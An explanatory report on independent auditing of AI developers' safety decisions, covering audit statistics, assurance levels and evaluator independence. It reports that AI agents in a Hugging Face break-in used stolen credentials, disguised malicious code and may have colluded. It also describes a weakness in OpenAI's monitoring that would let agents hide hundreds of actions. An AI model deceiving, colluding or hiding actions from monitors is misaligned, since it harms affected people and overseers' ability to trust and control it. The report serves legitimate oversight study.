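The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to submit one. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain assumptions about the damage from pollution.

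The regulator found the trial convincing enough to change its rules. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checking by academics, and it introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports the reform. Adoption makes it harder to dismiss the system as impractical, but doesn't prove that the effects lasted.

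### From smokestacks to AI models

None of these experiments involved AI models. A direct test could give a developer's own testers and an outside team the same models, time and computing power, and have both submit their results before seeing each other's. Equal access would be essential. If the outsiders had only a week and the developer's testers had a month, the outsiders would probably find less of what a model could do, and the developer's results would look candid even if its testers had understated the model's abilities.

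Comparisons like this work best when there is a right answer. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument at the same place in the same chimney and compare its reading with the auditor's. Some parts of AI testing can be checked in a similar way. Another team could give the March model the same biology questions in the same three ways and see whether it again scored 61% with the third. If the team got 75%, the auditor would have good reason to question the head of testing's measurements.

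But 61% was only the best score anyone had found. Another team might reach 74% with a fourth way of asking, which would show that the first team had underestimated the model. If the second team also got 61%, the model might still be capable of more, because both teams could have missed the same technique. Paying testers for accuracy based on such comparisons would reward them for agreeing with the people who checked their work, even when both were wrong.

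Some safety judgements cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, depends partly on how fast AI would have advanced without automation, which nobody can observe. The decision to launch in March also required a judgement about whether filters and quick restrictions would be enough to protect the public, and a launch without an accident would not prove that they were.

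Back-checks could therefore show whether the testers reported 61% honestly, but not whether the chief executive was right to refuse three more weeks.

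## Auditing a safety decision whose assessors had a stake in it

An auditor can still examine how the chief executive came to refuse the extra three weeks. She can find out whether the company followed its own rules, whether the testers' advice reached him unchanged, and whether the company's decisions over two years favoured release more often than the evidence explains. She should work in this order:

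1. Fix the criteria before reading any results.
2. Build a list of safety decisions from sources that the decision-makers do not control.
3. Compare that list with the company's log.
4. Check the interests people declared against share and pay records.
5. Rebuild the timeline of each disputed decision.
6. Have outsiders repeat a sample of the tests without knowing the original results.
7. Interview staff privately, including those who objected.
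8. Report everything the company refused to provide.

An auditor who learns how a decision turned out before reviewing it will find it hard to judge the decision fairly. If she knows that the March model did no harm in its first year, the chief executive's reasons will look better than they did on March 3, and the same reasons will look reckless if she knows that it did cause harm.

### Setting the criteria

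For the March launch, she might commit herself to four questions before opening the file:

- Did the decision comply with the rules in force that day, and with the rules as they stood before their last change?
- Did the testers' recommendation reach the chief executive in its original form?
- Do his stated reasons answer the question the testers had left open?
- Does the record include the interests of everyone who took part?

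The auditor should also write down what will count as a fault and what will count as favouring release, since her later calculations depend on both.

An audit needs criteria beyond the company's own framework, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak one. Brundage and colleagues would also draw criteria from regulations, international standards and good practice elsewhere in the industry, and would let auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. They acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a detailed set of criteria that the field accepts.

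*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a general-purpose assurance framework, comprising a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, standard interview questions for each kind of participant, a rubric of good practice and a report template. The team tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their opinion. The early results were encouraging, but neither organisation was assessing whether a model might help someone make a weapon.

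Fixed criteria can also cause an auditor to miss problems she did not expect. Brundage and colleagues therefore want her to register her questions and measures in advance but be free to widen the inquiry. She can do both if she dates each new question and explains what prompted it.

### Finding the decisions that are missing from the log

An auditor needs sources besides the company's log of safety decisions, because the people who made the decisions also decided what to enter. Release notes and customers' contracts give launch dates. Bills from a cloud computing supplier show when a large training run started, stopped and resumed. Outside testers know when they received a model, and victims of an incident know when they complained.

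These sources also help auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, which is auditing a company's best-known model and missing a riskier one that only its staff use. An internal model has no release notes, but someone still has to pay for the computing power it uses.

Suppose the log has 48 entries for the past two years. The auditor finds 30 safety decisions from other sources, and 24 of them are in the log. Coverage is 24 ÷ 30 = 80%. With only 30 decisions to go on, this figure is uncertain, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives a plausible range:

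range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is 0.8, n is 30, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is about 63% to 90%, so the log could be missing anywhere from about 10% to 37% of decisions.

She can also estimate how many decisions the company made altogether, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and catching more:

48 × 30 ÷ 24 = 60.

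Both calculations assume that the 30 decisions are a fair sample, which they probably are not. A public launch leaves many traces outside the company and is almost certainly logged, but a refused request for more testing may leave no outside trace and never be logged. The true coverage is therefore probably lower than 80%, and the true total higher than 60.

The six decisions missing from the log may be more informative than the percentage. If all six were rulings that a model needed no review, the company may not have thought of them as decisions. If they were all overrides, the auditor should find out who keeps the log. She still could not conclude that anyone had hidden them, because an overworked records officer could also have left out all six.

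### Following the money and the dates

Brundage and colleagues explain that an auditor has to know what incentives the writers of the documents faced before she can tell how far to trust the documents. She should therefore get the company's share ledger, payroll and bonus letters from the finance department and compare them with the interests listed in each decision record.

Some mismatches will be harmless. The head of testing might have declared $2.00–2.05 million of shares when the ledger shows $2.11 million, because the company revalued its shares the week after she signed. An undeclared bonus for launching by March 31 would be more serious. The ledger won't include a spouse's shares in a rival, a promised job or an unwritten assurance about promotion, so a perfect match shows only that people declared the interests the company already knew about.

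When building the timeline, the auditor should prefer machine records and outside documents to anything the participants wrote later. In the March case, she might find the following.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Sales team promises a launch on March 10 | Customer's copy of the contract |
| February 11 | In a trial of the third way of asking, the model gets 13 of 20 biology questions right (65%) | Test server's log |
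| February 12 | Chief executive raises the threshold from 60% to 70% | Version history of the framework |
| February 24 | Full test with the third way of asking: 61% | Test server's log |
| February 27 | Testers ask for three weeks | Sealed recommendation |
| March 2 | Head of product asks for a request of one week | Call log and a tester's note |
| March 3 | Chief executive refuses the three weeks | Decision record |

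The February 11 trial, which produced a score above the old threshold, is not in the decision record. The chief executive changed the threshold the next day, but someone reading the record would think he changed it 12 days before anyone had a score above the old one.

The omission may be innocent. A score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true score of about 43% to 82%, so a careful tester might well have waited for the full test before telling anyone. The server log proves that the result existed on February 11, but not that the chief executive had heard of it. The auditor would have to look for a message between the testers and his office that day, and ask both about it.

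### Repeating the tests blind

The outsiders who repeat the tests should not know the original scores, who first ran the tests or what the company decided. They need the same version of the model that the company tested, and a way to confirm that customers received that version. The company should not be able to watch the repeat tests, because it could then adapt the model or its explanations to the questions. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft EU regulation that would let the European Commission order developers to switch off logging that could track the Commission's evaluations. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, supports this. He also wants evaluators to test models with and without their safeguards, and to have more time when a model is complex or risky.

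Suppose the outsiders reassess 40 of the original testers' judgements, each a rating of how dangerous a model is on a scale from one to five. They agree with 28 and differ on 12. In 10 of those 12 cases, the original rating was more favourable to release.

If the original testers had no leaning in either direction, each disagreement would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Ten heads can occur in 66 of them, eleven in 12, and twelve in one, so the probability of a split at least this lopsided towards release is

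(66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.9%.

A split like this would be unusual by chance, but the calculation doesn't show why it happened. The outsiders may lean towards caution, since nobody blames an auditor's team for overrating a danger. They may have better tools than the original testers had a year earlier. One optimistic tester may also have made seven of the ten favourable ratings, in which case the auditor has far fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence.

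To link the pattern to money, she could check whether it is stronger when people had more to gain. Say seven of the 12 disagreements date from the month before a share sale, and in all seven the original rating favoured release. Among the other five, three did. This looks suggestive, but if the two exceptions were scattered at random among the 12 cases, both would fall among those five about 15% of the time:

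5/12 × 4/11 ≈ 0.15.

The auditor could reasonably report that the testers' ratings leaned towards release. She could not report that their shares were the reason.

### A clean result

Now suppose she examines 30 decisions chosen at random and finds no fault in any of them. The company will want to announce that its decisions are sound. But if one in ten of its decisions were faulty, the probability of drawing 30 good ones would be

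0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

That probability is small but not negligible, and it is above 5% for any fault rate below about 9.5%. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the sample size, which gives 3 ÷ 30 = 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need about 300 decisions, more than a developer is likely to make in several years.

The limit is lower if the company made few decisions. If it made only 60 and she checked half of them, up to four of the 60 (about 7%) could plausibly be faulty. Even one faulty decision might matter more than all the others together, so she should examine every override and every launch of a significantly more capable model, and sample randomly only from the rest.

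"No fault" also means only that she found no fault under the criteria she set at the start. All 30 decisions could still pass if both the testers and the outsiders missed a fourth way of asking the biology questions.

### Private interviews

Some of what the auditor needs to know will not be in any file, such as whether a team asked for less time than it wanted because it expected a request for more to be refused.

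The auditor should choose the interviewees herself, see them without managers or company lawyers present, and include people who have left. She should also invite staff who raised no objection, because otherwise an executive could identify the dissenters from her calendar. Asking everyone the same questions, as in the set interviews Kim and colleagues designed, makes it harder to guess from her report who said what. One useful question is how long, before anyone mentioned a launch date, each tester thought the work would take.

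Companies do not always let outside assessors choose their own team members and interviewees. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside research groups would assess its models and safeguards. According to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside team and choose which staff the team may speak to. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose whom it interviews. Those employees may be frank, but readers of the resulting reports should know who chose them, because OpenAI might have left out a tester whose account would embarrass it.

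### When the company refuses

The auditor's report should list what she asked for, what she received, and what the company refused to provide and why. If it contains only her findings, readers cannot tell whether a file held nothing troubling or she never saw it.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company, if it refuses access without adequate justification. They compare this to established practice in financial auditing, where an auditor who cannot get enough evidence will normally qualify her opinion or decline to give one. They also want a fair way to settle disputes about access, such as arbitration.

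Suppose the company turns down three of the auditor's 50 requests in the March audit. It won't send her the biology questions, because they could help someone make a weapon, but it lets her read them in a locked room. She has no reason to hold this against the company. It withholds a lawyer's memo as privileged but gives her the date, author and recipients. She should count this only slightly against the company, since companies have legitimate reasons to protect legal advice. It also refuses, without giving a reason, to hand over the head of product's messages from March 2. She could then accept the tester's account of that day's call, unless other evidence contradicts it.

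She should not then assume that the messages prove a bribe. An adverse inference is a way to decide a particular disputed point when one side withholds the evidence. If auditors used it to assume the worst about every gap in the record, companies would have good reason to refuse them access altogether.

The company should be able to correct factual errors in the auditor's draft and respond to its conclusions. The file should include the company's comments and the auditor's replies, so that a later reader can see whether she changed a finding because it was wrong or because the company disliked it.

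### How much an audit can assure

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different justification. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Could find | Could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests on one system and a few internal papers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
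| AAL-2, moderate | Months; decision records, samples of test logs, interviews across the company | Favourable tests picked out from the rest; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
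| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe how sure the auditor is of their findings, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards were poor.

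The audit of the March launch would need roughly AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor could test the model and read the decision record, but would mostly have to take the company's word that the record was complete. At AAL-2, she could find the six missing decisions and the February 11 trial if they were in the areas she sampled. At AAL-3, she would see major decisions as the company made them, and could object between March 3 and March 10 instead of writing about the launch two years later.

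In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and cited METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks as one of the first examples. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

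The main argument for stopping at a lower level is cost. A small developer whose models lag well behind the leaders could spend $1 million on an audit and learn little that mattered. That argument weakens as the danger grows and when the people being audited have strong reasons to cut corners. AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Someone with $200 million of shares may never deceive anyone, but the assumption is riskier for him than for a salaried official.

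### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Three patterns can help an auditor with limited time choose which decisions to examine first, although honest companies will sometimes produce each of them.

A threshold that changes just before a release is the easiest warning sign to spot. The change may be innocent, since people often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they first apply it. That may be what happened when Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025. The auditor should ask who proposed the change and when, and whether the company has ever tightened a rule at a similarly inconvenient time. Credit rating agencies in the United States must publish material changes to their methods, with the reasons and the likelihood that existing ratings will change. They must also apply a new method consistently to all the ratings it covers. Under the same rule, an AI developer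 would have had to announce in February that the 70% threshold was likely to change the March model's classification.

Testing may also end earlier than planned. Testers usually report the best score anyone has got out of the model, so more testing can raise the result but not lower it. If the model has already passed the danger threshold, the testers have their answer, but stopping early after a reassuring result is more worrying. The auditor should look for a stopping rule that the testers wrote beforehand. For example, "Stop when three new techniques in a row add less than two points" would have kept the March tests going, since each technique had added 13 points.

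The third pattern is a series of overrides that all favour release. Even perfectly fair executives might overrule their testers eight times, each time to launch sooner. Testers look for danger, so most of their disputes with executives will be about whether to wait. When the testers say a model is ready, executives who want to sell it have nothing to override. An auditor would therefore be wrong to use the coin-toss calculation again, which would put the odds against such a record at 255 to 1.

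She would learn more from how often executives accepted a request to wait. Eight refusals out of 30 requests would suggest that they are fairly open to persuasion, while eight out of eight would suggest that they are not. She should also compare what happened after each refusal with what the testers had feared.

### Look-back reviews

Sometimes a conflict comes to light long after the decision. A look-back review re-examines the judgements it may have affected.

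Suppose an analyst at an American credit rating agency rates an airline's bonds in May and joins the airline in September. She may have been hoping for the job when she chose the rating. According to *Conflicts of Interest and Credit Rating Agencies*, the agency must conduct a review if she took part in rating her new employer during the year before the rating action, even if she did nothing suspicious.

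In 2014 the SEC, the American securities regulator, adopted rules on what a credit rating agency must do when it finds that a conflict of interest influenced a rating. Under Rule 17g-8, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the agency must promptly determine whether the current rating needs to change, then publish either a revised rating or an affirmation of the current one. If it has done neither within 15 calendar days of the discovery, it must place the rating on watch and explain publicly that the conflict influenced the rating.

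The rule allows for the possibility that a biased judgement is still correct. The agency may find that the analyst was generous to the airline for bad reasons but that the airline deserved the rating anyway. Investors also learn of the problem within about two weeks, before anyone knows whether the rating was right.

Its weakness is that the agency investigates itself. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the agency discovers the influence, so an agency that is slow to find any faces no deadline until it does. An AI developer should therefore give the review to an outsider and count the deadline from the day it discovers the interest rather than the influence.

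In the March case, suppose the company learns in September that on January 15 the head of testing was privately promised a bonus for punctual launches. Suppose also that the register and the decision records show she has taken part in seven judgements since January 15, four of them on models still in use. Someone else should repeat her most important tests on those four, starting with the model that could do the most harm. Within 15 days the company would confirm each assessment, revise it or publicly mark it as under review.

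The list should include later judgements that relied on the head of testing's assessment. If the company approved a June model partly because it was no more dangerous than the March one, any mistake in her March assessment carries over to the June approval, even if she was on leave at the time.

Correcting the assessment may not undo the harm. An AI developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

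### The August 2026 review of OpenAI

The best-documented outside inspection of an AI incident so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and methods, so others can assess the review as an audit.

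They and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

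The review therefore examined the conduct of AI agents rather than the decisions of the people in charge. It could not establish why OpenAI's responders had advised against stopping the test on June 27, or who decided to resume it on July 7, although both dates fell within the period. The review is not evidence that commercial pressure did or did not affect those choices.

Within its scope, the evidence was substantial. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search.

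To check how much they were still missing, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript in their collection, much as an auditor would compare independently found decisions with a log. They concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts lacked some of an agent's activity, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message in it, up to about 3% of all relevant messages could have come from agents they never saw.

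All the data came through OpenAI. The investigators could request more but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and, it said, closed it to its own researchers too. Restricting access to a model that has just taken part in a break-in is an understandable precaution, so this would justify at most a weak inference against OpenAI. But it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. METR had argued in July that such investigations should examine how a model's motives arose from its training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That question was also out of scope.

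OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. The investigators were allowed to describe the terms of the engagement, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stood by their findings. Their disclosure lets readers take this pressure into account.

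The review is hard to assign to one of the audit levels that Brundage and colleagues define. It took six days, which is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, but the transcripts were a kind of internal evidence that belongs to a higher level.

### When an AI model does the auditing

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially since many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model.

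The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, under a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

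Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, though he expects that to change with future models, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The practical alternative to using AI was to read far less, and the investigators judged that a similar inquiry without it would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

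A developer that uses its own model as an assessor has a conflict of interest, and it has trained the model, chosen the version and often written its instructions. The model itself does not have a conflict in the way the head of testing does, because it has no shares or promotion at stake. Using the model to assess its own conduct, or that of closely related models, also creates a self-review problem, as in Claude's review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report, even if the developer intends no bias.

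The problem also arises in routine testing, where a developer may use its own model to grade another model's answers. Suppose such a grader produced the March model's score of 61%. The auditor has biologists mark a random 100 of the answers again, without seeing the grader's marks. They disagree with it on eight. In seven cases the grader had failed an answer that the biologists considered correct, and in one case it had passed an answer they considered wrong. The corrected score is

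61 + 7 − 1 = 67%.

With a sample of 100, the corrected score could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 72%. The March model might therefore have already been above the 70% threshold, in which case the marking would be at fault rather than the testing.

An auditor who uses AI tools can check them in a similar way. She might plant 50 transcripts containing known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the tool reports. If it finds all 50, it could still be missing about 6% of similar cases, and more of any kind she did not think to plant. A person or a random-number generator should choose the samples for human checking, because a tool that picks its own examples can leave out the ones it got wrong. She should also keep the tool's instructions and output so another auditor can repeat the analysis.

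The auditor could run a second company's model over the same transcripts and have people read every case on which the two models disagree. This would protect against flaws peculiar to one developer's models, but not against flaws that both models picked up from similar training data. The second company may also be a competitor with an interest in making the first look bad.

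## Keeping the outside auditor independent

The auditor of the March launch may have interests of her own. If her firm needs the developer's next contract, she might find the missing February 11 trial and describe it as a minor gap in the paperwork, even if no one has threatened her. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and strongly influence the terms. An assessor who wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to avoid findings that could keep her from being invited back.

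Evaluators have begun to write common rules. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard is AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also leaves evaluators free to choose their methods. The Forum recommends these terms as a baseline for contracts, but it can't make a developer accept them. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, is one of the eight founders, so he has an interest in the standard's success.

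### Fees

OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the findings. An auditor could still expect to lose the next job if her report is harsh. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this problem with CNBC (2026), asking whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report.

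One safeguard is to limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures suit AI, because there are few leading developers. A firm that audited only six of them, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each and exceed both limits. It could take on other clients, but to keep a $1 million audit within 10% it would need $9 million of other income. The firm might also be tempted to sell advice to a developer it audits, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep consulting strictly separate.

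METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no fees or donations from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Without the second rule, people with valuable shares in a developer could become METR's main donors, and a report that lowered the share price would also reduce METR's income.

The rule costs METR money that it could spend on competing with those companies for researchers. METR can afford this for now. CNBC reported that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But donors can lose interest, and some may hope to have their own views on AI risk confirmed. METR's conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

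Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the opposite approach. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market fee because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A general grant may leave the auditor feeling grateful without any record of what the developer bought, which a fee's contract would show.

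### Free access to models

METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. They can be worth a lot. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers spend around $600 a day on tokens. If 30 researchers at an evaluator used as many on 240 days a year, the developer's gift would be worth

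30 × $600 × 240 = $4.32 million.

An evaluator that charges a developer nothing but receives free tokens worth $4.32 million a year could lose more by offending the developer than an auditor with a $1 million contract. The evaluator could reduce this dependence by accepting free tokens only for evaluations, paying the public price for the rest, and publishing the value of what it received for free. If evaluations used a quarter of the tokens, the evaluator would pay $3.24 million a year for the rest.

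Evaluators need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model and cannot simply buy access. METR, for example, can test a released model without its developer's help, but not an internal one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes her whole method.

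A contract could guarantee the auditor access to the developer's next three models, whatever she concluded about the first. The developer would be committing itself before it had built those models, and it might later doubt her competence or discretion. It would therefore need a way to end the contract for cause, with someone other than the developer deciding whether the cause was sufficient.

### Shares

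Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor own no direct equity in the developer she audits and disclose any indirect stake, for example through an investment fund. Everyone else on the team should disclose their equity but could keep it. This rule is looser because many AI experts hold shares in developers, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Former employees of an unlisted developer may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly. Apollo is stricter and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company.

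Suppose the only available specialist in getting a model to reveal its knowledge of biology left the developer last year and owns $1 million of its shares. The auditor could ask him to devise a fourth way of asking the questions, but have somebody else run and score the test and write the conclusion herself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who did the real work. They suggest having the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The report should also list each contributor's work and financial holdings.

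The auditor should disclose shares in the developer's rivals too, since she might profit from a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would let readers spot bias in either direction. Some specialists would dislike making their wealth public, but a register could give ranges rather than exact amounts, as the medical reports do.

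### Future jobs

An auditor who hopes to work for the developer may not want to offend it, and one who recently worked there may trust former colleagues too readily. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving from auditing the developer to working for it, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues would require one for audits at AAL-2, the level that the March audit needs.

The field is so small that cooling-off periods would make audits harder to staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at specialised evaluators of frontier AI. If a firm of 30 had hired six people from developers in the past year, a 12-month cooling-off period would keep a fifth of its staff away from their former employers' audits. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let recent employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead. An auditor barred from moving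 to a developer for a year would want compensation, because she would have to turn down some of the best-paid jobs in her field.

Developers might welcome a waiting period because it could protect their secrets. They worry that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could take secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. To prevent that, the waiting period would have to cover jobs at rivals as well as at the developer an auditor had audited, which would cost her even more.

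A whole firm can have a similar conflict. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The owners of such a firm could gain far more from a sale than from any audit fee. They could promise not to sell the firm to a developer for several years after auditing it, but this might rule out their most profitable sale.

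### Who picks the auditor

A developer can influence an audit before it starts by choosing a lenient auditor. Most contracts are individually negotiated and confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer talked to stricter firms first. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder to shop for an auditor who accepts less access or a narrower scope.

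Even when several audit firms accept the same standard terms, a developer can still choose the friendliest one. As a safeguard, the developer could publish which firms it approached and why each negotiation failed. Some firms would object, since a firm rejected only for its price might look unreliable. The more effective safeguard is to have someone else choose the auditor, and the main proposals for reforming audits differ over who that should be.

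### Control over publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing and make the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause on research publications doesn't limit its review to those grounds. In June 2026, METR (2026) stated at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Similarly, the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

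Stricter terms applied to a pilot review at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

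Some secrecy was reasonable here, because publishing a weakness before OpenAI fixed it could help an attacker. That justifies delaying publication, but a permanent veto would also protect the company from embarrassment. A contract could limit redactions to security flaws, trade secrets and personal data, set a deadline for requesting them, and require the report to mark each redaction.

Someone besides the auditor and the executives should also read the auditor's full report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the board and sometimes to regulators. They also describe a case in which METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could therefore comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A second firm could do the same for an auditor's report, though more people would then see the developer's secrets.

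### Choice of interviewees

It matters whether a tester can tell the auditor about the March 2 phone call without telling her employer. Under Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

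Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake. But there may be no independent evidence of what an executive said on the phone, and Apollo could then publish an employee's accusation about the call only if OpenAI confirmed it against its own executive.

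A better contract would let the auditor speak privately to anyone and would restrict topics instead of people. For example, it might exclude the design of an unreleased product, but not who shortened a test. The developer would have to accept that an engineer might occasionally reveal too much. Employees would also need a written list of what they may discuss, since few people will risk their jobs on their own interpretation of a confidentiality policy.

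### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. On September 12 Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, promising evaluators "employee-like access". On September 29 President Trump presented a one-page, voluntary White House accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. He called it "morally binding". CNBC pointed out that neither the pledges nor Trump's support settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

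Anthropic's first embedded evaluators were to come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic decided to pay Accenture directly because it considered the work urgent, but argued that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture is so large that one audit would hardly affect its income, so it could easily meet a 10% limit. The rule against selling other services to the same client matters more for a firm of that size.

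OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October raised doubts about its pledge to embed assessors. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, attributing the dismissals to violations of its policies on sensitive information, and said it was still committed to the pledge, CNBC reported.

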